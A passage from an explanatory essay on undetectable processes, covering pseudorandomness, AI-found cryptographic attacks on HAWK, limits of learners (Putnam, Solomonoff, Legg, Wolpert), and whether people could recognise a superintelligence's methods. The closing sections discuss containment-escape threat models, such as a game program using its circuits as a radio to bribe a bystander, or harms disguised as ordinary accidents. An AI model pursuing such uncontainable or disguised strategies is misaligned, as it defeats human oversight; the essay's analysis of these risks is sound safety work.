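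By Bayes' rule, the observed gigabyte is overwhelming evidence for the generator, whereas data from a perfect simulation favour neither hypothesis. The probability of getting exactly this string was about 1 in 2¹²⁸ if the generator made it, and 1 in 2 to the power of eight billion if coin flips did. But to know that the generator could have produced this string, the observer has to know that some seed leads to it, and finding that out is infeasible. More data would not help, because the opening bytes already determine the seed.

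The maker can therefore be far less capable than the observer, since the program fits on a few pages and runs on a laptop. If one-way functions exist, a process can be undetectable from its output to any observer limited to feasible computation, however capable. Some limits apply even to a learner with unlimited time, but showing this requires a different argument.

The observer might still learn about the generator another way. Someone tapping an encrypted phone call can't tell the signal's contents from coin flips, but knows that two people are talking. The maker can also choose seeds badly. Between 2006 and 2008, a programming mistake in the Debian operating system left only about 32,000 possible keys for each key type and size on a given kind of machine, so an attacker could try them all.

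### How safe is the assumption?

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle the best-known question in computer science, whether every problem with easily checked solutions is easy to solve. If every such problem were easy, finding a seed would be easy, because checking one is easy. The main evidence for one-way functions is that people have tried for decades to reverse the likely candidates and failed. Two findings from 2026 show how such evidence can mislead.

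One example is HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was considering as a standard. Its designers took a highly regular lattice, a grid of points in a space of many dimensions, and disguised it. Anyone could see the disguised lattice, but only the owner of the secret key was supposed to be able to undo the disguise.

HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The one researcher working with it was not an expert on lattices and mostly helped manage the project. The attack uses a symmetry of the lattice that nobody had exploited before. One copy of the model had dismissed the idea before another copy made it work.

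The symmetry lets an attacker search a smaller space. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis) shows that recovering a key of size n can be reduced to finding the shortest vectors in lattices of about n/2 dimensions. This cut the estimated work for the smallest version of HAWK, which its designers had published as a challenge, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's code recovers such a key in under four hours on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026).

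Anthropic says this halves HAWK's key strength, meaning that HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as before. The work needed to break the larger versions fell slightly less. *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026) gives a drop from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ steps for the middle size and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for the largest. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, 2¹⁰⁸ steps would still take about ten million years.

HAWK's designers withdrew it anyway, because longer keys would have made it too slow to compete. One of them, Léo Ducas, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that the design was weaker than hoped but the underlying mathematics had not failed. Three or four earlier attacks had come very close, he says, and a human researcher reached similar results later the same week.

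The other finding is about two textbook problems. The first, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the standard method takes about n² steps. The second, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every two of n places in a network, and the standard method takes about n³ steps. For decades nobody managed to lower either exponent, so computer scientists adopted the hypothesis that nobody could and used it to argue that many other problems were hard too.

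Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses. They lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Ignoring the method's enormous fixed overheads, the new 3SUM exponent would save about 1.6 per cent of the work on a list of a billion numbers. Halving the work would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

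Researchers had proved that a fast method for a certain problem about triangles in networks would give fast methods for 3SUM and shortest paths. They took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Claude then found a fast method for one version of the triangle problem, and the old proofs showed how to use it to speed up the other two problems, which disproved the hypotheses.

The new method computes only selected entries of a large table of products. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gives a simpler version, in which the basic step computes each entry by adding six products and subtracting a seventh. The six come from a common pool, so the result of one multiplication can be used for many entries.

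An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to check and improve some cryptographic schemes based on the difficulty of a related problem, and Claude found the algorithm instead, with no human input along the way. The schemes belong to a branch of cryptography that requires only a much smaller gap between the honest user's effort and the attacker's. An attacker might need, for example, the square of the user's effort. The algorithm also refuted the usual hypothesis about how hard the related problem is.

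Neither finding shows that one-way functions are impossible. The HAWK attack weakens one candidate but still takes exponential time. 3SUM and shortest paths were never candidates in the full sense, because n² and n³ steps already count as feasible. Computer scientists have written down a single function that is one-way if any function is. Finding a feasible way to reverse it would show that no one-way functions exist, but nobody has done that.

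Both findings weaken the argument from long failure because they relied mostly on old tools. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The new method for 3SUM builds on an identity from 1981 and an algorithm from 1982, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities. However, some announced breaks are wrong. Fernandez describes a claim from August 2026 that, if correct, would have threatened much of lattice cryptography, but other researchers found a false step in it within days.

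The generator in the gigabyte example is probably safer than HAWK. It could use AES, the most common cipher of its type, which scrambles data in at least ten rounds. Claude Mythos Preview made an attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack still requires about 10³¹ messages encrypted with the secret key, and the full cipher is unbroken. Cryptography Engineering explains that designers can make such ciphers as messy as they like. HAWK and other public-key schemes need a tidy mathematical problem with a secret shortcut, and people have found only a handful of those. A pseudorandom generator needs no shortcut, so it could remain secure even if every public-key scheme were broken.

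### How much information does the string contain?

The usual measures of information don't account for the computation needed to find the seed. Claude Shannon's entropy, which measures the average uncertainty about a message, is at most 128 bits for the gigabyte, because the seed determines the rest. Its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the string, is only slightly more, since the program must also include the generator. But an observer who can't find the seed can't predict any of the eight billion bits better than by guessing.

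In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure of usable information that accounts for the observer's limits. They fix the set of prediction methods available to the observer and measure how much the observer's best prediction improves after seeing some data. Suppose someone encrypts a letter with a published key. The encrypted text determines the letter, so by Shannon's measure it contains all the letter's information. But it contains almost no usable information for a reader without the private key until someone decrypts it. Decryption therefore adds usable information, even though in Shannon's theory no processing of the encrypted text can add information about the letter.

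Finzi and colleagues go a step further and separate what a limited observer can learn from what looks random to it. They consider every program P that can model the data within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(x))

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the number of additional bits needed to encode the data x using the program, where P(x) is the probability the program assigns to x. When their sum is minimized, the first term is the *epiplexity*, or learnable structure, and the second is the *time-bounded entropy*. A string that alternates 0 and 1 has little of either, while a series of coin flips has a lot of entropy and almost no epiplexity.

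Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator, like a string of coin flips, has time-bounded entropy of nearly n, the full length of the string, and epiplexity close to a small constant. The best feasible model of the gigabyte therefore treats each bit as a fair coin flip.

A short program containing the generator could easily produce similar strings, but it would not be a better model, because a model must also be able to calculate the probability of a given string. To do that, the program would first have to find out whether any seed produces the string. An observer can therefore understand a generator completely and still be unable to detect that it made a particular string.

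The team also trained language models on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule determined each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The models saw the starting row and had to predict the row after 48 steps. They learned to do this quickly with a rule known as rule 15, kept improving slowly with rule 54, and made no progress with rule 30.

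But computing the right answer takes only 48 × 64, or 3,072, applications of the rule, which a patient person could do by hand in an afternoon. The rule 30 result therefore describes those models under that training, not every feasible observer.

A smaller experiment comes closer to the search for a seed. The researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells from the models. The models learned to allow for the hidden cells, but the computation needed grew exponentially with the number hidden, as one would expect if they were in effect trying every possibility.

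### Does nature hide its rules?

The gigabyte came from a cipher, which people designed to hide the rule behind its output. Cipher designers look for every regularity they can think of and change the design until it disappears. Most natural processes have not been through anything similar. Evolution may come closest, since a moth that zigzags unpredictably is harder for a bat to catch, but the moth's path only has to be unpredictable to the bat.

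Natural processes that are hard to predict usually still leave plenty of statistical evidence. For example, someone could tell a weather record from coin flips just by knowing that January is colder than July.

Rule 30 is a more awkward case because nobody designed it to hide anything. Stephen Wolfram found it while going through all 256 rules of this type, and in the 1980s he proposed using it as a cipher. In 1991 Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach showed that a personal computer could recover seeds several hundred bits long from its output. The output of this very simple rule had looked random to people for years, but it was far less secure than it appeared.

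Some physical changes are also easy to produce but practically impossible to reverse. As far as physicists know, the smoke, ash and light from a burning letter together still determine what it said, but nobody could ever compute the words from them. The fire itself is easy to detect, though, and only the details of the past cannot be recovered.

If one-way functions exist, a process can therefore be undetectable to a far more capable observer, but it doesn't follow that many natural processes are. It is hard to estimate how many might be, because a natural process whose rule was as hard to find as a good cipher's would look like noise. Wolpert suggests that processes beyond human understanding may lie behind events that physicists call random, which is at least possible in this sense. If a rule that hard to find determined when uranium atoms decayed, the timings would pass every feasible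 test for randomness. Passing those tests is evidence against rules that are easier to detect, but it gives no reason to think that any rule exists.

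## Why every learner misses some process

Observers miss the rule behind the gigabyte made from a 128-bit seed only because they can't search for 10¹³ years. With enough time, a *learner*, a program that predicts the next item of a sequence from the items so far, could try every seed and then predict the rest. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that every learner misses some process, even with unlimited time and memory.

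Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define exactly how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. In *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic*, Putnam says that no such definition can achieve what "any reasonably good inductive judge" might. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg sets out the two demands that the argument places on a learning method: it should eventually come to expect any pattern that a program can produce, and a program should be able to carry out the method. Putnam proved that no definition of Carnap's kind can meet both demands, and the proof extends to any learner.

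### The opposite sequence

For any learner that predicts the next bit of a sequence, there is a sequence on which it is wrong every time. The first bit is the opposite of what the learner predicts before it has seen anything, and each later bit is the opposite of what it predicts after seeing the bits so far. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after Cantor's proof about lists of real numbers.

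A program can produce the sequence by running the learner and reversing each answer, so it needs only the learner's code and a few extra lines. This works as long as the learner always gives an answer.

For example, suppose a learner predicts whichever bit has been more common so far, and predicts 0 if there is a tie.

| Bits so far | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
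| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |
| 10101 | 1 | 0 |
| 101010 | 0 | 1 |
| 1010101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence that defeats this learner simply alternates between 0 and 1. A learner that guesses 0 twice and then repeats the bit from two places back makes only one mistake on it. But that learner gets every bit of 11001100... wrong. A learner that looks back four places can learn both sequences, but not 1111000011110000... One that looks back eight places can learn all three, but fails on a sequence with runs of eight.

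A learner that reversed the original learner's answers would also have predicted the alternating sequence perfectly. Its program is hardly longer than the original, so a sequence that one learner fails to predict may be easy for another of about the same size. But the reversed learner is wrong every time on a row of zeros.

Putnam thought that scientists escape the problem because they don't follow a fixed rule from data to prediction. They propose theories and use the first one that fits everything seen so far. This method settles on the true theory if that theory is computable and somebody proposes it. But as Sterkenburg explains, if a program generates the proposals, then the program and the method together are just another learner, with its own opposite sequence. If no program could generate them, the method depends on an uncomputable source of theories, and Carnap could have relied on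 the same source. So if everything scientists do is computation, the argument applies to the whole scientific community.

### Guessing at random

Randomising its guesses doesn't help a learner much, as Legg (2006) explains in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* The program generating the sequence can calculate how likely the learner is to guess 0 or 1 next, and output the less likely bit. If the learner would guess 1 with a probability of 70 per cent, the program outputs 0, so the learner has a 30 per cent chance of being right.

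The best the learner can do is guess 0 or 1 with equal probability for each bit, which makes it right about half the time and requires no learning. The maker of the sequence only needs to know how the learner uses its coin flips, not how they will land.

### From prediction to detection

The argument so far is about prediction, not detection. A learner that has been wrong a hundred times in a row has strong evidence that something is working against it, since the chance of guessing a hundred fair coin flips all wrong is about one in 10³⁰. It could report this and still get the next bit wrong.

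But a similar construction can also prevent detection. Suppose an observer compares the hypothesis that some process is producing the bits with the hypothesis that they are coin flips. Its idea of "some process" is a weighted mixture of every pattern it takes seriously, including the pattern of always contradicting it. By Bayes' rule, each new bit multiplies the odds in favour of a process by

P(bit | process) / ½

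The mixture's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to 1, so at least one of them is no more than ½. If the maker always supplies that bit, the odds never rise. An observer who gives 1 a probability of 60 per cent will see a 0, which multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Someone who began by thinking there was a 1 per cent chance of a hidden process will never think it more likely than that, although a program not much longer than their own reasoning produces every bit. (If the program can calculate the probabilities only approximately, the odds may rise very slightly.)

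### Gold's learner, which can't tell that it is right

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied a less strict test. A learner sees examples from an unknown language, which here means any set of strings, and guesses a grammar after each one. It *identifies the language in the limit* if it makes finitely many wrong guesses and then keeps to a correct one. The encyclopedia article *Language identification in the limit* notes that the learner need not be able to announce that it has succeeded, since a counterexample might always come later.

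Gold proved that for some collections of languages, no learner can identify every language in the collection if it sees only examples of what belongs to the language. For example, suppose the hidden set is either all the positive whole numbers or all those up to some maximum. A teacher repeats 1 until the learner guesses that the set contains only 1, then adds 2 and waits until the learner guesses 1 and 2, and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, it has failed on a finite set. If it makes them all, the teacher eventually lists every positive whole number and the learner never settles on an answer, so it has failed on the infinite set.

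The proof doesn't assume that the learner is a program, so an oracle wouldn't help, but better evidence would. If the teacher also says which numbers don't belong to the hidden set, a simple learner succeeds. It first guesses the set of all whole numbers. If the hidden set is finite, the teacher will eventually name a number that doesn't belong. The learner then goes through the finite sets from the smallest up, keeping each until the evidence contradicts it.

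Some cognitive scientists have used Gold's theorem to argue that children must be born with knowledge of language, because adults rarely tell them which sentences are impossible. Johnson (2004) notes that people disagree about what the theorem shows. No single learner can identify every language in the collection, but the theorem doesn't show that any particular language is unlearnable. For example, a learner that always names the right grammar for English identifies English immediately.

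### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that learns every sequence a program can produce. It treats all possible programs as explanations of the data, discards those that disagree with what it has seen, and lets the rest vote on the next bit. A program of k bits has a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so an explanation ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. In a slightly simplified form:

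M(x) = sum of 2⁻ᵏ over all programs whose output begins with x

P(next bit is 1) = M(x1) / M(x)

Here x is the string so far, and x1 is the same string followed by a 1.

A k-bit program that produces the sequence always keeps its weight of 2⁻ᵏ. Each time the predictor gives the true next bit a probability of ½ or less, M falls by at least half. M starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2⁻ᵏ, so this can happen at most k times. The predictor therefore makes at most 100 mistakes on a sequence from a 100-bit program, however long the sequence is.

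No program can carry out ideal prediction. If one could, a slightly longer program could produce the opposite sequence, in which every bit is the reverse of the one predicted. The ideal predictor would then have to learn that sequence while getting every bit wrong, which is impossible. The practical obstacle, which Turing found, is that no general method can tell a program that is slow to produce its next bit from one that never will.

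Running more programs for longer improves the estimate of M from below. But a prediction is one value of M divided by another, so it may rise or fall as the estimates improve, and nobody can tell how far it is from its final value. Sterkenburg considers counting such endlessly revised estimates as predictions, and finds that learners in this wider class have opposite sequences too. An oracle that identifies which programs will stop would make Solomonoff's predictor workable, but someone with the same oracle could then make a sequence that defeats the predictor.

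### How large a powerful learner must be

Legg asked whether a short program could at least learn all the simpler sequences. He measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and a learner's by the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions, so adding useless code to a learner doesn't make it more complex.

Suppose reversing a learner's answers takes 50 extra bits of code. A 1,000-bit learner then fails on some sequence that a 1,050-bit program generates. For the same reason, a learner that can learn every sequence up to a complexity of one million bits must be at least 999,950 bits long. In general, a learner that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must have a complexity of at least about n.

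Legg also shows that such learners exist and need to be only slightly longer than n bits. His example learner has a built-in count of how many programs of up to n bits go on producing output forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until that many have produced the next bit, then predicts the bit produced by one that agrees with the data so far. Eventually it chooses only among programs that never stall. No general method can calculate the count, so somebody would have to supply it.

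A sequence can be complex without being hard to learn. A program that always predicts 0 learns any sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros, though it first gets about half a million bits wrong.

Legg's last theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough to discuss such programs has a limit. When n is above that limit, nobody can use the axioms to prove that a particular program learns every sequence up to complexity n. Suppose such proofs existed for n = one million. A short program could work through all possible proofs, stop at the first such proof, and print the learner it describes. This program needs only its own code and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write, so it would be a short description of the learner. That is impossible, because such a learner has no description much shorter than a million bits.

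Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language the limit is around 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary text. A learner beyond the limit may still be as powerful as its builders hope, but they could only test that, not prove it. Legg concludes that developing very general learners must at some point become mainly experimental. The theorem doesn't prevent proofs of more modest claims, such as that a program learns every repeating sequence.

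### Devices inside the universe

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future from the present state of the universe. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) divides what this "demon" needs into laws, data and computation. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) shows that a demon inside the universe would still fail at something even with all three.

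Wolpert starts from the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An *inference device* is anything with a setup and a yes-or-no conclusion, both of which depend on the history. The setup includes the question the device must answer. The device might be a person with a telescope, a computer running a forecast, or someone reading a diary, so the definition covers observation, prediction and memory.

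A device *infers* a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. For example, to infer whether the sky will be cloudy or clear at noon, a device needs one setup for "Will it be cloudy?" and another for "Will it be clear?". For each setup, the device must answer correctly in every possible history with that setup.

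No device can infer its own conclusion. If someone asks it "Will you answer no?", both answers are wrong. A question about the outside world can be unanswerable for the same reason. Suppose every state of the universe has exactly one past and one future, and a device gives its answer at 11 o'clock. The histories in which it says yes lead to a certain set of states at noon. If the question is whether the universe at noon will be in a state outside that set, the device can't answer correctly, because a yes puts the universe inside the set and a no puts it outside.

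More time or computing power doesn't remove the limit, and neither does writing the right answer into the device's program. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, adds that Laplace couldn't get around it by building more demons and an overseer to choose among them, because the overseer and its demons form one large device that also has a question it can't answer.

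Wolpert's theorem about two devices is less obviously a trick. If the devices are independent, meaning that any setup of one is possible together with any setup of the other, then at least one of them can't infer the other. Call them Alice and Bob. To infer Bob's conclusion, Alice needs one setup that makes her answer always match Bob's, for the question "Does Bob say yes?", and another that makes it always differ, for "Does Bob say no?". Bob needs the same two setups for Alice. But if Alice uses her matching setup while Bob uses his differing one, their answers must be both the same and different, so the two devices can't both have the setups they need.

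The proof doesn't involve intelligence, so it doesn't show that the more capable device is the one that succeeds. The devices also don't have to form a ranking. Wolpert proves that three devices can infer one another in a circle, with Alice inferring Bob, Bob inferring Carol, and Carol inferring Alice, if each pair is independent but the three together are not.

### A box with two lights

The assumptions behind these theorems are fairly weak. The device must be part of the universe, able to reach either conclusion, and guaranteed to answer correctly. Wolpert admits that some of the proofs are "almost trivial". His definition counts even accidentally correct answers, which makes the impossibility more general, since a stricter definition would only exclude more devices.

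A more serious criticism is that the unanswerable questions may not matter. *Laplace's Demon* (2014), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, discusses Wolpert's result and a one-page argument by Josef Rukavicka. Rukavicka suggests asking a predictor whether you will watch television or listen to the radio this evening, then doing whichever it didn't predict. The post objects that the prediction might take longer than a day to calculate, and that Rukavicka assumes we are free to defy it. One reader comments that few people would complain about a demon that predicted the stock market perfectly but couldn't handle paradoxes. Wolpert himself says the limits are often irrelevant, because people usually care only about particular quantities.

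A device without free will can defy a prediction. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes red if someone enters the prediction "green", and green if they enter "red". An electronics student could build one, yet even the most capable mind could not enter a correct prediction. But anyone who sees what the mind has entered can predict the light perfectly, and so could the mind itself if it wrote its real forecast on paper and kept it from the box.

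Keeping a forecast secret doesn't avoid Wolpert's theorem, because a private conclusion is still part of the universe. Secrecy does limit the theorem to questions that depend on that conclusion. Ismael thinks a predictor inside the universe also faces a more ordinary obstacle, which is that it can't infer from any collection of facts that nothing else exists. An event a year from now could depend on something happening nearly a light year away today, and no signal from there could have reached the predictor yet.

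### Each mind and every mind

Putnam's argument proves that every learner misses some process, but not that all learners miss the same one. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. The learner that looks back two places learns the sequence that the simplest learner missed, and learners with longer memories learn the sequences after that.

Wolpert proves that for any quantity, some possible device infers it, though he counts any suitable pair of mathematical functions as a device, whether or not anyone could build it. Scientific American describes his theorem as showing that no device inside the system can ascertain certain quantities. That could be true of the devices a universe happens to contain, for instance if an overseer can use all of them, but it isn't true of every possible device.

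If a program can produce a sequence, a learner that contains that program predicts the sequence correctly. But to write this learner, somebody would already have to know the process, so its existence doesn't mean that anyone looking for the process would find it.

All the minds that ever exist could also miss the same process. Legg shows that for any length n, there is a single sequence that no learner shorter than n bits can learn, although a program only slightly longer than n bits produces it. If the universe has room only for learners up to some size, there is a sequence that none of them can learn. Pooling their efforts would not help unless together they amounted to a longer program.

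### Does nature contain such sequences?

Putnam complained that Carnap's method couldn't learn a pattern in which red objects occupied the prime-numbered places. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Putnam was right that people could discover the pattern if it occurred, but Carnap's reply raises the question of whether nature contains the sequences that a good learner would fail to learn.

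The sequence that defeats every learner below a given length is a poor candidate for a natural process. Legg describes one short learner that eventually masters any sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. After n bits, it runs every program up to n bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit with one that fits. A sequence that defeats this learner must therefore keep producing bits that take at least 2ⁿ steps. If the 100th bit were one of these, computing it at 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 40,000 years. A natural process that a computer could simulate at anything near normal speed therefore can't defeat this learner.

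The learner itself, however, is too slow to be practical. Predicting the bit after the 50th could take about 2¹⁰² steps, or some 160,000 years at the same speed. For ordinary natural processes, then, the limit comes mostly from the amount of computation needed, as with pseudorandom strings, and not from Putnam's argument.

Putnam's argument is a practical concern only when a process responds to a particular learner. A process that doesn't depend on the learner would contradict a hundred predictions in a row only by a one in 10³⁰ coincidence, or because the learner is bad at an ordinary pattern, like the learner defeated by alternating bits. A process can reliably contradict a good learner only by running a copy of it or getting its predictions some other way.

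An approximate copy may be enough to gain an advantage. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built a machine that played a game against people by guessing which of two options they would choose. It kept track of simple habits, such as whether players repeated a choice after winning, and it won somewhat more than half the time. The machine was far less capable than its opponents, but it used habits they had not noticed in themselves.

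A more capable mind could do the same to a less capable one much more thoroughly. A householder with a good enough model of the mouse could put the cheese wherever the mouse was not going to look. Nobody else may be able to run even a rough copy of the most capable mind, and then only something that finds out its predictions can reliably contradict them. The most capable mind can avoid Ismael's box by keeping its predictions secret, but this is harder if it has to act on them where others can see.

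## Could people recognise the methods of a more capable agent?

People might fail to predict what a more capable agent will do, fail to think of everything it could do, or see its plan and not expect it to work. The third failure would be by far the most serious, but the usual arguments and examples often support only the first two.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, quotes the editor John Campbell's rejection: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think writers face this problem whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than their own.

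Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers therefore gave up the ability to predict its moves when they made it better at chess than they were.

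Yampolskiy (2019) presents this argument as a short proof in *Unpredictability of AI*. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. The proof rules out only perfect prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that people could do better than chance. A beginner can predict that Deep Blue will recapture a queen when every other move loses, but someone who predicts 39 moves out of 40 may still lose the game because of the one they missed.

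A reader of the Arbital entry objects that a person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper to predict every move. The entry allows for help from machines, but not for unlimited time. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. Someone who checked one position a minute would need nearly 70,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its search, so the principle holds for any prediction made before the game ends.

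People can often predict what a more capable agent will achieve even when they can't predict how. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident they will reach the airport. Similarly, he expects Kasparov to beat a weaker grandmaster, although he would guess the same next move for either player.

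Arbital makes this point more precise with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose you estimate the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue chooses its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect RandomBlue to be much easier to beat. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, you probably missed why the move is good.

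One reader of Yudkowsky's post found this unremarkable. A thermostat set to 20°C lets people predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The reader is right, but the example shows that people can make such forecasts only if they know the system's goal and have reason to think the system can reach it. Someone who didn't know a superintelligence's goal could predict little about the outcome.

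People might still recognise a more capable agent's work. Arbital suggests that people who found a giant alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables could infer that somebody had designed it to carry energy, even if they couldn't tell what the energy was for. But this inference needs some knowledge of engineering. Physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911, so an engineer in 1900 wouldn't have known why anyone would want the cables to be so cold.

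### Options that nobody listed

People can list everything an opponent could do in noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 possible games, and anyone who knows the basic strategy can draw against a perfect player. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that the list is complete and the draw is assured only if the opponent is limited to moves on the board. A program that could use its circuits as a radio might get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player.

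MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, considers a computer system that accepts only one kilobyte of input. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, far too many to list. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the system do something its designer did not intend. Someone who had tried a billion random inputs every second since the universe began would almost certainly have found none of them, but an attacker who understood the system could look for one directly.

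The attacker does not need to be cleverer than the designer, because the attacker is searching for bad inputs rather than coming across them by accident. Arbital similarly notes that a program less competent than people overall may still surprise them if it searches where people find it hard to look.

The dialogue also describes how companies used to send email from addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and received the replies, some of which contained bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. The companies had overlooked this possibility, but anyone who hears about it understands it at once. People who fail to list an agent's options may therefore still be able to recognise them.

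### An air conditioner in the tenth century

Yudkowsky calls an agent *strongly uncontainable* if it has strategies that people would not expect to work even after seeing them. His example is an air conditioner shown to someone from the tenth century.

A householder of that time would understand the problem of a hot house. They might suggest living somewhere cooler or running a stream through the living room. Suppose someone shows them the blueprint of an air conditioner. It has a sealed loop of fluid-filled metal tubing that runs partly indoors and partly outdoors, with a compressor and a narrow valve between the two parts. Wires lead to the compressor.

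The householder may well know that evaporation cools things, since people had long kept water cool in porous jars. But they are missing several other facts:

- The temperature at which a liquid boils depends on the pressure. One common refrigerant boils at about 5°C under three and a half times normal air pressure, and at about 50°C under thirteen times. It can therefore evaporate indoors, taking heat from the room, and turn back into liquid outdoors on a hot day, giving the heat off again.
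- Compressing a gas makes it hotter. This is how the fluid becomes hotter than the air outside, so that heat will flow out of it.
- There are substances that evaporate and condense at convenient temperatures and pressures. Nobody in the tenth century had made a modern refrigerant.
- Electricity can turn a motor, which drives the compressor.

Without these facts, the machine looks worse than useless. Its motor gives off heat, and its outdoor tubes get hotter than the summer air. Even someone who drew the exact blueprint by luck would have no reason to build it. The householder's judgement could be perfectly reasonable:

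P(house gets cooler | blueprint) is low

P(house gets cooler | blueprint and missing facts) is high

This failure only concerns judging the plan in advance. Once somebody switched the machine on, the householder would feel the cold air and could trace it to the box in the wall. They would then have excellent reason to believe that some unfamiliar process was cooling the air.

The example also doesn't involve a difference in intelligence. People of the tenth and twentieth centuries had the same kind of brain, and a tenth-century baby brought up today could learn to repair air conditioners. To be strongly uncontainable, an agent needs only to know something useful that people don't.

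Yudkowsky leaves open whether people could understand a superintelligence's methods after seeing them work and hearing them explained. The householder could understand the air conditioner after some physics lessons, but a chimpanzee in the same cool room never could. History can't show whether people would be more like the householder or the chimpanzee, because it records only the inventions that people came to understand.

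There are two main reasons to expect strong uncontainability. First, some domains are complicated and only partly known, such as human psychology, where new ways of influencing people have often come as a surprise. Second, people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the true laws of nature. The second reason is sound but limited, because new knowledge rules out some possibilities as well as adding others. For example, alchemists hoped to turn lead into gold with chemicals, but modern chemists know that this won't work.

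### From surprising methods to catastrophe

Several writers on AI risk take the possibility of unrecognisable methods as a reason to fear catastrophe. The argument has four steps.

1. A superintelligence could act through causes that people do not include in their picture of the world.
2. If it did harm in this way, people would register the harm but could not identify its source.
3. A defence built by listing threats stops only the threats on the list.
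4. So such defences are incomplete against a superintelligence.

The first step doesn't apply in every domain, because people understand some of them too well. A lead atom has 82 protons in its nucleus and a gold atom has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons and leave the nucleus alone, so even a superintelligence couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. But other methods can work. In 2025, physicists at CERN reported that near-collisions in their particle accelerator had turned tiny amounts of lead into gold by knocking out three protons.

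Another objection comes from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe. If some undiscovered law of physics allowed travel faster than light, visitors could have reached Earth from much further away, so their absence is some evidence that no such law exists. The evidence is weak because there may be no other civilisations. It also applies only to powers that would have left traces here, which a new way of persuading people would not.

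Yampolskiy quotes two writers who thought people could predict quite a lot about a superintelligence. Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to exclude possibilities. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread into space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Both ideas narrow down what might happen, but a person who accepted them could still be surprised by the superintelligence's methods.

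The second step is weaker than the first. A harm that fits no known cause gives people a reason to look for an unknown one, just as the unexpected glow on his screen led Röntgen to look for its source. The greater danger is a harm that looks like an ordinary illness, accident or market crash, because people would think they already knew the cause.

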